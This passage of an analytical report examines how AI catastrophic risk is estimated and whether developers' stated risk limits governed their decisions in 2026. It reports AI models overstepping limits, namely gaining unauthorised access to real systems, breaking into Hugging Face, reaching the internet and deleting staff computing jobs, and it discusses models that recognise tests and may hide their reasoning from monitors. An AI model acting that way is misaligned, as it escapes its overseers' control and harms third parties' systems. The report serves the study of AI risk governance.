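*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. They were asked how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match the best of five teams of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting experiments.

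The experts' median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

Most participants thought AI models would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025. By the experts' own reasoning, their 2028 forecast should have been five times higher.

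A later study found an error in the opposite direction. A nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. It randomly assigned some of them to use AI models as well as the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict how many novices would complete all three of the main tasks:

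| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |

In the actual trial, about five people succeeded in one group and four in the other. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a modest benefit from AI, but probably not one as large as the forecasters expected. It tested models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date. The virologists knew the most about laboratory work and made the worst predictions, although there were only 17 of them.

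Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. No simple correction, such as doubling every estimate, would have fixed both errors.

The median forecaster in the second study also put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. But individual forecasts in that study varied widely, so the figure may be less reliable than the matching medians suggest. A quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. When 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% and the range narrowed substantially. They had also seen each other's forecasts by then, so some may simply have moved towards the group, and their closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean their forecasts were more accurate.

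Uncertainty about severity makes the range even wider. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the danger from individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus, using past attacks, comparisons with other rare events, forecasts and interviews. It compares the present risk with the risk if AI enabled a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers plan. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own figures. The brackets below show 90% ranges, and none of the figures account for new safeguards.

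| | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, present risk | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) |
| Righetti, with AI help | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Reviewers, present risk | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
| Reviewers, with AI help | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

In Righetti's estimate with AI help, the highest probability in the range is about 87 times the lowest. The ratio for expected deaths is about 250, because an epidemic might kill 100,000 people or 10 million. The reviewers' medians are similar to Righetti's, but this supports the estimate less than it seems to, because the reviewers filled in the same model. If the model leaves out something important, their estimates probably do too.

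### The extinction-risk tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds.

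In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute later checked the forecasts for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by then. It found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. On average, experts had given a 24.6% chance to the results that AI achieved on four benchmarks, and superforecasters had given 9.7%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to one of those results, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

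Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple formula that extended existing trends. The median of the group's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's forecast, which is a good reason to combine estimates instead of relying on one expert.

Accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views on extinction, so the institute can't yet use these track records to tell whether 1% or 6% is closer to the truth.

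How researchers ask the question may also affect the estimates. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement pointed out that, in a related survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds (such as 1 in 10,000) instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the tournament's participants were probably less affected, because many experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but he gave no data on how much less they were affected.

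### When a rough estimate is enough

An imprecise estimate can still show that a risk is above or below a limit. Righetti's range for the yearly chance of an epidemic caused with AI help is 0.15% to 13%. If society will accept at most 0.01%, even the bottom of the range is 15 times the limit, and officials can require safeguards without waiting for a better estimate. If the limit is 1%, it falls inside the range, so the estimate does not show whether the risk is too high.

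The tournament's figures can be useful in the same way. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, a 1% risk of extinction is about 1 in 8,000 a year, and a 6% risk is about 1 in 1,300. A society with a limit of 1 in a million a year for extinction would want to reduce the danger in either case. It would need to settle the disagreement between the two groups only if it suspected that both estimates were more than a hundred times too high.

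Rough estimates are therefore most useful for showing that a risk is too high. Showing that safeguards have brought a risk below a strict limit is harder, because the whole estimated range must lie below a very small number.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends rough estimates by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Engineers had warned against the launch, although they had no large statistical trials to rely on. NASA still had to choose whether to launch, and people making such choices have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities. AI developers are in the same position, since delaying a model also has consequences. This is a good reason to make an estimate, but it doesn't show that the estimate should settle the decision.

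### Why very small estimates deserve distrust

When experts calculate that a disaster is extremely unlikely, their calculation may itself be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, analyse this problem. The underlying theory may be false, the model may leave something out, or someone may have made an arithmetical mistake. The total probability of disaster is therefore

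P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

If a sound argument implies a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed and the risk would then be 1%, the total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000. This is a hundred times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower, but an estimate of one in a million can fall by at most one in a million, while it can rise much further.

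Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case and concluded that the risks were larger than the official estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the collider would create a disastrous black hole. To treat that as the total risk, people would need to be almost as certain that the physics contains no relevant mistake, and nobody can be that sure. The risk could still be tiny even if the argument was flawed, because most mistakes in a physics argument would not imply that the Earth will be destroyed.

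In AI, a flawed safety argument could be much more serious. Suppose a model would carry a 2% yearly risk of a major cyberattack without safeguards, and the developer calculates that its safeguards reduce this to one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that criminals find a way around all the safeguards, the yearly risk is about 1 in 5,000.

The developer can lower the estimated risk by adding a second safety argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each has a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. In the earlier example, where the risk is 1% if everything fails, the total falls to about two in a million. But two safety arguments for the same model often rely on the same tests and the same staff, so a single mistake could invalidate both.

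Taken too far, distrust of small probabilities would rule out almost everything, since anyone can invent a terrible outcome and point out that the argument against it might be wrong. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that people who warn about AI claim probabilities that are far from tiny. That reply works for estimates such as 1%, but it would not help with a future model whose estimated risk is one in 100 million. Reviewers would then have to ask whether anyone can describe a plausible way for the argument behind that estimate to fail.

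### Average losses that depend on the rarest events

A limit on the expected loss requires an estimate of the average, and the average can depend mostly on disasters too rare to appear in any records. Suppose that an attack costing $1 million happens once a year and that larger attacks come in sizes of $10 million, $100 million and so on. The expected yearly loss depends on how quickly attacks become rarer as they become larger:

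| An attack ten times larger is | Expected yearly loss if the largest costs $1 trillion | Expected yearly loss if the largest costs $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times rarer | $2 million | $2 million |
| 10 times rarer | $7 million | $9 million |
| 5 times rarer | $127 million | $511 million |

In the top row, large attacks are so rare that they hardly affect the average. In the bottom row, each attack size adds twice as much to the average as the next smaller size. Half of the $127 million average comes from the $1 trillion attack, which happens about once every 16,000 years. A century could easily pass without any attack costing $1 billion or more, and an analyst relying on records from that century would estimate the yearly loss at about $7 million.

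If there were no largest attack, the totals in the bottom two rows would keep growing as the analyst added larger sizes, and the average would have no finite value. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme values are this common. A standard example is

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α

where m is the smallest loss and α determines how quickly larger losses become rarer. The average is αm/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. If α is 1.1, the average is finite, but half of it comes from the largest 1 in 2,000 losses.

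Murray and colleagues think the damage from a cyberattack probably has a heavy tail, and warn that their method may not capture it. They represent damage with a distribution that has a minimum a, a most likely value m, a maximum b and an average of (a + 4m + b)/6. If the minimum is $100,000 and the most likely value is $1 million, raising the maximum from $10 million to $100 million raises the average from about $2 million to $17 million. The average can therefore depend more on the experts' opinion of the most extreme attack, which they have the least evidence about, than on their opinion of a typical one.

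In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the possible losses from climate change have a heavy-tailed distribution because limited data leaves people unsure how widely future outcomes might vary. The probability of an extreme loss therefore falls more slowly as the loss grows than it would under a bell curve. He also assumed, as economists commonly do, that additional consumption becomes more valuable without limit as people approach having nothing. Together, these assumptions imply that the expected benefit of protecting future consumption is infinite, so society should be willing to give up almost everything today to protect it.

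The main reply, from William Nordhaus and other economists, is that the result depends on treating the worst outcome as infinitely bad. People cross roads to save time despite a small chance of being killed, so they evidently don't treat their own death as infinitely bad. If well-being has a lowest possible level, the expected loss is finite and society can compare it with the cost of prevention. Weitzman accepted that some bound was needed, but the answer could then depend heavily on where economists set it.

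This reply seems right, and it also applies to AI. A catastrophe could kill at most the roughly 8 billion people alive, so the loss has an upper bound. But that bound could be far higher if we also count the future generations who would never be born. The expected loss would then depend mainly on an ethical judgement about how much those generations count and on the probability of extinction, which forecasters cannot estimate well.

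A limit can be set on the chance of losing more than a stated amount even when the average loss is infinite, because that chance is still defined. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer this kind of figure. But someone still has to estimate the chance of a loss that has never happened.

### Harms missing from the list

SaferAI's nine scenarios cover only part of the risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues often had to narrow a scenario to make its estimate more accurate, so they could not calculate the total risk. They say a completely new kind of attack would require a different method. Righetti's study likewise leaves out state attacks and anthrax, which does not spread from person to person.

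Adding up the modelled scenarios probably gives too low a figure, because it leaves out any scenario the developer hasn't modelled. If a developer's limit is 0.1% a year and its scenarios add up to 0.06%, it meets the limit only if everything it has left out adds less than 0.04%. Outside experts can look for missing scenarios, and the developer can check whether real incidents match the ones on its list. If three of last year's ten serious incidents matched no listed scenario, the list is clearly incomplete. A match for all ten would be encouraging, but only weak evidence that the list covers disasters that could happen only with a more capable model.

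Risk is hardest to estimate for AI systems that might escape human control. Ziosi and colleagues point out that there are no relevant historical data on such escapes. They add that a frontier AI risk may involve several interacting scenarios instead of one dominant one, so it is unclear how to express the risk as a single number.

### Model tests as evidence of risk

Developers know much more about their models' test scores than about terrorists or criminals, so they would like to estimate risk from the scores, as SaferAI does. But this method works only while models fail some of the tasks. One leading model completed 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench in May 2024, and another had reached 55% by late 2025. Once models complete every task, further improvement changes neither the score nor the risk estimate. Developers can write harder tasks, but experts then have to judge again what each score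 means.

A high score may also exaggerate the danger. An AI model had already matched leading virologists on the written test when Active Site ran its trial, yet novices with access to AI did no better in the laboratory than those without it. A written test doesn't measure whether someone will handle cells correctly or notice a contaminated sample. A trial with people is better evidence, but it takes months, and newer models may be available before the results come out. Murray and colleagues add that some trials are practically impossible, because nobody can recruit a state's best hackers and compare their espionage with and without AI.

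Test results can also be misleading if a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a developer puts a model in 1,000 situations where it could sabotage its users' work, and it never does. If the situations are typical of real use, the developer can be 95% confident that the sabotage rate is no higher than 0.3%. But if the model recognises 900 of them as tests and behaves differently when it does, only the other 100 provide evidence about real use, and the upper limit rises to 3%. If it recognises them all, the tests provide almost no evidence about real use. The developer may not know how many tests the model recognised, which makes the figure hard to correct.

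Murray and colleagues rank test tasks by difficulty and judge a model by the hardest one it can complete. But the order of difficulty may differ between models, so a new model might fail several tasks ranked as easy and still complete one that matters greatly to an attacker. Better tools can also make a test result out of date, even if no new model is released.

### Ranges and margins of safety

The simplest improvement is to publish a range, which helps outsiders distinguish a well-supported estimate of 1% from a guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU Code of Practice accepts both numerical ranges and verbal ratings such as "moderate", and Anthropic describes some of its risks in words. A verbal rating avoids false precision, but nobody can compare it with a numerical limit unless the company says which probabilities it covers.

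Regulators also need a rule for comparing a range with a limit. Righetti's median estimate of the risk with AI help is 1%, while the top of the range is 13%. With a limit of 2%, the risk would be acceptable if regulators used the median but not if they used the top. They should choose the rule before seeing the estimate, for the same reason they should choose the limit in advance.

The range itself may be too narrow. People have reason to be less certain when their estimates are far from everyone else's, but Murray and colleagues found this pattern to be strong in some of their experts and almost absent in others. A range can reflect only the doubts that experts have, so it leaves out the possibility that all of them are wrong about something they never considered.

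A margin of safety can allow for some of this. The EU code requires one that covers improvements in a model after its assessment, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people get around. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often fail to include such margins.

The right size for the margin depends on the errors it has to cover. The biology experts thought the risk would rise fivefold once AI matched the virologists, and AI did so years earlier than most of them expected. A tenfold margin would have covered that mistake, but it would not cover the hundredfold error in Ord and colleagues' example or the 200-fold gap between the outbreak forecasts. A thousandfold margin might cover both, but few powerful models could then meet a strict limit. A margin may also leave room for harms missing from the list, but nobody can say whether it leaves enough.

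### Limits on particular scenarios

SaferAI's proposed short-term limits, which cap the chance of a specified event, are also easier to check. If a developer accepted at most a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a novice uses its model to make influenza virus, researchers could test part of its claim to meet that limit with a trial like Active Site's. Experts who disagree about the estimate can identify which step they disagree on, such as how many people would try.

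However, a developer could meet every such limit and still impose a large total risk. With 20 independent scenarios, each at its limit of 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance that at least one happens is about 2% a year. Limits on particular scenarios also don't protect against one that nobody has described. They work best alongside a cap on the total and general safeguards that don't depend on predicting the exact attack, such as monitoring for unusual use.

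### Precaution when harm is irreversible

Researchers call it deep uncertainty when experts can't agree on the probabilities, or even on what might happen. One response is to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A developer that followed this rule would not build a model that might cause human extinction, however unlikely that seemed. The rule doesn't use risk estimates, so errors in them can't affect the decision.

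But other options can have terrible worst outcomes too. Without advanced AI, scientists might fail to stop a pandemic that kills billions of people. A government that halted AI development might let a hostile state build it first. If extinction is possible whether or not a developer goes ahead, the rule no longer favours caution, and people have to estimate how probable extinction is on each path.

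A more moderate approach counts irreversible harm more heavily. A developer that waits six months can still publish a model's weights, but once it publishes them, it can't recall the copies other people have made. Waiting is especially valuable when the developer expects to learn something in the meantime, for instance from a laboratory trial or outside experts who try to defeat the safeguards. This can justify caution even when the best estimate of the risk is slightly below the limit.

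Delay can also cause irreversible harm, since patients may die waiting for a medicine that AI could have helped to discover. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when the possible harm from proceeding is very large, the delay is short and the developer has a definite plan for improving its estimate. It is much weaker when the delay is long and nobody expects to learn anything, because the developer would face the same decision later with no better evidence.

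## What developers have stated and whether it has governed their decisions

A company can ignore its stated risk tolerance, or halt a dangerous project without having stated one. To find out whether stated limits affect decisions, outsiders have to compare what companies wrote with what they later did. The statements are easier to study than the decisions because the frameworks are public.

### How twelve frameworks scored

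In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria from SaferAI's proposal for AI risk management. For each company on each criterion, they gave a percentage score, quoted the relevant text, explained the score and suggested improvements.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have improved a great deal by copying the others.

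| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Setting a risk tolerance is in the last row, where companies have the fewest good examples to copy. Every company scored below 25% on defining one. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could check. The researchers looked for any measurable conditions, including ones without numbers, so the low scores don't just reflect SaferAI's preference for probabilities.

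However, SaferAI graded companies against an ideal it wrote itself, so a company that prefers capability thresholds to risk tolerances would lose marks for a choice it could defend. The complaint about vague wording is harder to dismiss, because most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but a company that promised only to consider a pause could hardly violate its framework by continuing development.

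The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader, using 33 indicators in six areas and covering safety practices outside the frameworks. That makes it the better guide to a company's overall behaviour, while the SaferAI study gives more detail on what each company has promised. The institute's separate comparison of frameworks is useful for checking them against the EU code's requirement for measurable thresholds.

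Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice, and that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. Their scores could therefore overrate a company that breaks its promises and underrate a careful one with a short document.

Several of the frameworks have also changed. Anthropic received its 34% before February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause. Google DeepMind added a lower set of thresholds in April, and OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework. Stelling and colleagues had found that some earlier revisions weakened commitments without a clear reason. Unless a company publishes its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards.

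### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic has published unusually detailed evidence about its own practice. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August and covering events up to 15 July, assesses three dangers: misaligned models that deliberately cause serious harm, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in February and raised the rating to "low" in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In July, Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. The models were supposed to be in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

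According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the risk "low" because of "increased uncertainty", although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". It had not concluded that its models had become more dangerous. Choosing the higher rating was a sensible use of a margin of safety, since the incidents had shown that staff could be wrong about what their models were connected to. But Mowshowitz points out that "very low" was never consistent with the rest of the argument. One of the argument's eight main claims rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and the total risk can't be lower than the risk from one source.

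The report also disclosed a long failure in Anthropic's protection against biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's filters for dangerous requests and answers did not run on some contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The conversations were exempt because they were labeled as internal use. About 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges with the models during that period.

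Anthropic's February rating of the risk from weapons had therefore relied on a safeguard that was partly switched off. The company later raised that rating from "very low" to "low". There is no sign that any contractor tried to build a weapon. Anthropic's main worry was that other similar gaps might exist, and Mowshowitz agrees that this is the right concern.

The report lists other failures. An employee's AI agents ran without monitoring on computers that held very sensitive resources, and staff noticed only after an agent deleted other people's computing jobs. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts of models behaving deceptively out of the training data had not worked for several generations of models. In about 5% of the training episodes for a model called Mythos Preview, the model's written reasoning influenced its reward. Such training can teach a model to hide its thinking, which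 makes its written reasoning less useful as a warning sign.

Anthropic's framework was the best rated in the SaferAI study, but one of the company's main safeguards was partly off for most of 2025 without the company noticing. This lapse could not have affected the score, because a framework describes the filters a company intends to run.

### What "low" means and what followed

Mowshowitz writes that no strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium" risk, so the conclusion rests partly on impressions. He would lean towards "medium" for misalignment, but without such a definition, neither he nor Anthropic can show that the other is wrong.

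Anthropic gives probabilities for one danger, a well-resourced group developing a new biological weapon much worse than Covid-19. According to Mowshowitz, it estimates that each such group has a 1–10% chance of trying and that each attempt has a 1–10% chance of success. If an attempt succeeds, there is a 5–20% chance per decade that someone uses the weapon or lets it escape. Multiplying these figures gives a risk per group of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade. For ten groups, the range would be about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches the overall range Mowshowitz reports.

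The high estimate is about 0.2% a year, or 20 in 10,000. Britain's Health and Safety Commission treated 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable for accidents that kill 1,000 people, and this weapon could kill millions. But Anthropic's figures seem to describe the overall danger from such groups rather than the part its models add, so it's unclear from them what probability Anthropic would call "low".

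Moving from "very low" to "low" does not seem to have obliged Anthropic to do anything. Its policy adds requirements if the company finds a high risk across the industry, which is a much more serious conclusion. Anthropic did more safety work that summer but presented it as a response to the incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in Anthropic's models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. It also described changes the company had made in the month since disclosing the incidents.

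Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cybersecurity incidents. While preparing material for METR, the evaluation organisation, staff found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of these for its model Claude to review. The search found no other incident as serious.

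Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic kept its existing level of security against theft of its models, which is not designed to stop theft by states. The company also decided not to release an internal model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than its best public one. It started using Model 2 internally only where it had better controls. Risk may have been a reason not to release the model, but Mowshowitz notes that the company could have had other good reasons, such as having built it for specialised internal work.

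METR reviewed the misalignment part of the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. A review of this kind can test only the report's argument, so it can't discover that the filters are off if the report says they are running.

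### One threshold through 2026

The threshold for AI-accelerated research is a better test because Anthropic defined it in advance and reached it within the year. The company revised the definition in April and again in July. Mowshowitz found the new wording more detailed and harder to follow, but acceptable.

A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would meet the threshold. Anthropic tracks this partly by testing whether models can find the root cause of problems its staff have already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and the company thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score about 85%.

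The other way to meet the threshold is for the pace of progress to double. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the policy counts the pace as doubled when one year brings progress that would have taken two without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. These conditions make the threshold harder to meet, but the policy makes it easier by requiring only that Anthropic "observe or expect" the doubling.

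Anthropic's policy distinguishes this from a doubling of researchers' productivity. If AI halves the time it takes to write code but experiments still take weeks to run, each researcher may produce far more code while the models improve only slightly faster.

Anthropic chose a doubling as an early warning of a feedback loop in which AI research speeds itself up until a year brings the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in computing power. The company wants to act well before that, but a warning set this early is hard to measure.

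| Date in 2026 | Assessment |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's public report puts the acceleration below a factor of 2 |
| 2 November | Anthropic tells investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR estimates a factor of about 2 |
| 9 November | Anthropic judges that its new model Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold, but is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors it has met the threshold, based mainly on what it expects of future models |

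METR had criticized Anthropic's evidence since May, when its review of the February report found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and questions that were too coarse. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it.

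METR then got much better access. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, along with employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

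The factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. That range was wide enough to support almost any honest answer to whether Anthropic had reached 2.

Whether a company has crossed its own threshold can also depend on small differences in how the threshold describes AI's contribution. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. METR's central figures would therefore not meet a threshold that required AI to double the pace by itself, but Anthropic's threshold requires only that AI account for a substantial part of the increase.

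In August, Anthropic had to decide whether it was above or below a threshold of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version of its report than in the public one. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible", and METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. That difference from 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty, so METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

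In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. METR considers it plausible that these models had crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking they had not. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read her colleagues' later report, thought Anthropic had crossed it by November.

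Outsiders can't settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. This is a real concern, and a reason to give an outside evaluator access to data the public can't see. But METR could not publish the forecasts for future models, and Anthropic's decision five days later relied on its own expectations of such models.

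### What meeting the threshold required

Anthropic's policy does not require a general pause at this threshold. In the August report, the company listed four kinds of work that it planned to complete by the time its models reached it:

- ambitious research into protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers
- records of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models
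- systematic tests of its models' behaviour, including examination of their internal workings and attempts to fool the tests
- internal testing of safeguards that finds more ways around them than all the participants in its public reward programmes together.

In August, Mowshowitz found that Anthropic had made marginal progress and was not close to finishing. The company could have caught up by November. It could also argue that the deadline has not arrived, because its decision concerned models it expects to build. In its filing on 10 November, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

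Meeting the threshold may also have activated Anthropic's promise to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. But Anthropic will often lack the information to tell whether one is, so it may never have to keep this promise.

The policy Anthropic replaced in February was stricter. It required security against theft by states once a model could dramatically accelerate AI research. If the acceleration of 2026 met that threshold, Anthropic would have had to stop, build that security or use the policy's escape clause. Such security is now only a recommendation to the industry, and Zinner quotes Anthropic as saying of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

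The threshold still had some effect. Anthropic had to measure its acceleration, give METR access and publish a conclusion that many investors might not have welcomed. It also had to correct its prospectus. The first version, in October, warned that Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later the company added that this had already happened.

### OpenAI's pauses and its first Critical model

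OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026. Axios reported on 18 August that the company was pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks. The pause followed a break-in at Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. The company reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. When it restarted, it ran frontier training without live internet access and had its strongest models continually test the containment. It also built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

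Neither pause followed from a published threshold. OpenAI's framework sets out what staff should do when a model reaches a given level of ability, but both pauses happened because a model had got somewhere it shouldn't have been. A stated risk tolerance might have covered this. An escape is evidence that the company underestimated the risk, so staff could have corrected the estimate and checked whether it still met the limit. Without a stated tolerance, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the risk on 1 October was acceptable or only lower than on 20 September.

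The release of GPT-6 Astra is better evidence that a stated threshold can affect a developer's conduct. The model was the first that OpenAI rated Critical, and the company released it with strengthened protections only two days after announcing the rating. The timing suggests that OpenAI had prepared the safeguards before the announcement, even though its framework had not specified them. A threshold is supposed to encourage this kind of preparation.

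In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* supported the rating. Both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run, whereas an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. However, the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

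Under these conditions, the test measured the model's ability rather than its residual risk. It shows that OpenAI did not exaggerate when it called Astra Critical, but not that the safeguards were good enough for release. The results also came three months after the model's public release.

### Prior limits and incidents

| Action in 2026 | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning (August) | An incident |
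| Anthropic raises its misalignment rating (August) | Incidents, which increased its uncertainty |
| Anthropic searches 481 million transcripts (August–September) | An incident that its first search had missed |
| OpenAI strengthens Astra's protections (September) | A threshold from 2025 |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable training (September–October) | An incident |
| Anthropic declares its research threshold met (November) | A threshold from its policy, last revised in July |

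In these few cases, companies stopped work only after something had gone wrong. Thresholds led them to assess models, add protections and publish conclusions, but not to stop work.

The list probably understates the effect of limits. Companies have to explain incidents, which attract attention, but if a team decides not to build a model because it would cross a threshold, there is no incident and the company may never announce the decision. A limit can also shape the response to an incident even if nobody mentions it, since staff who have spent years preparing for dangerous models may recognise one sooner.

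Companies adopted frameworks so that they would act before a model caused harm, so it is still worrying that in these cases the models reached other people's computers first. The damage appears to have been limited. But a company that relies on incidents to reveal its mistakes needs the early ones to be small, and there is no guarantee of that with biological weapons or a model that escapes permanently.

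### Staff, computing power and money

If risk determined the level of risk management, a company would spend more on safety when its assessment of the risk rose. The published figures are too scattered to show whether this has happened, and most cover particular tasks rather than whole budgets.

The clearest example of an increase in risk management came after the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI introduced monitoring that takes about 20% more computing power. OpenAI's pauses, which also followed incidents, stopped some of its most valuable research for almost two weeks in the autumn.

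In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible for this research in 2024, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received that share. Outsiders can check a percentage more easily than a word like "sufficiently", but only if the company publishes how much computing power it allocates.

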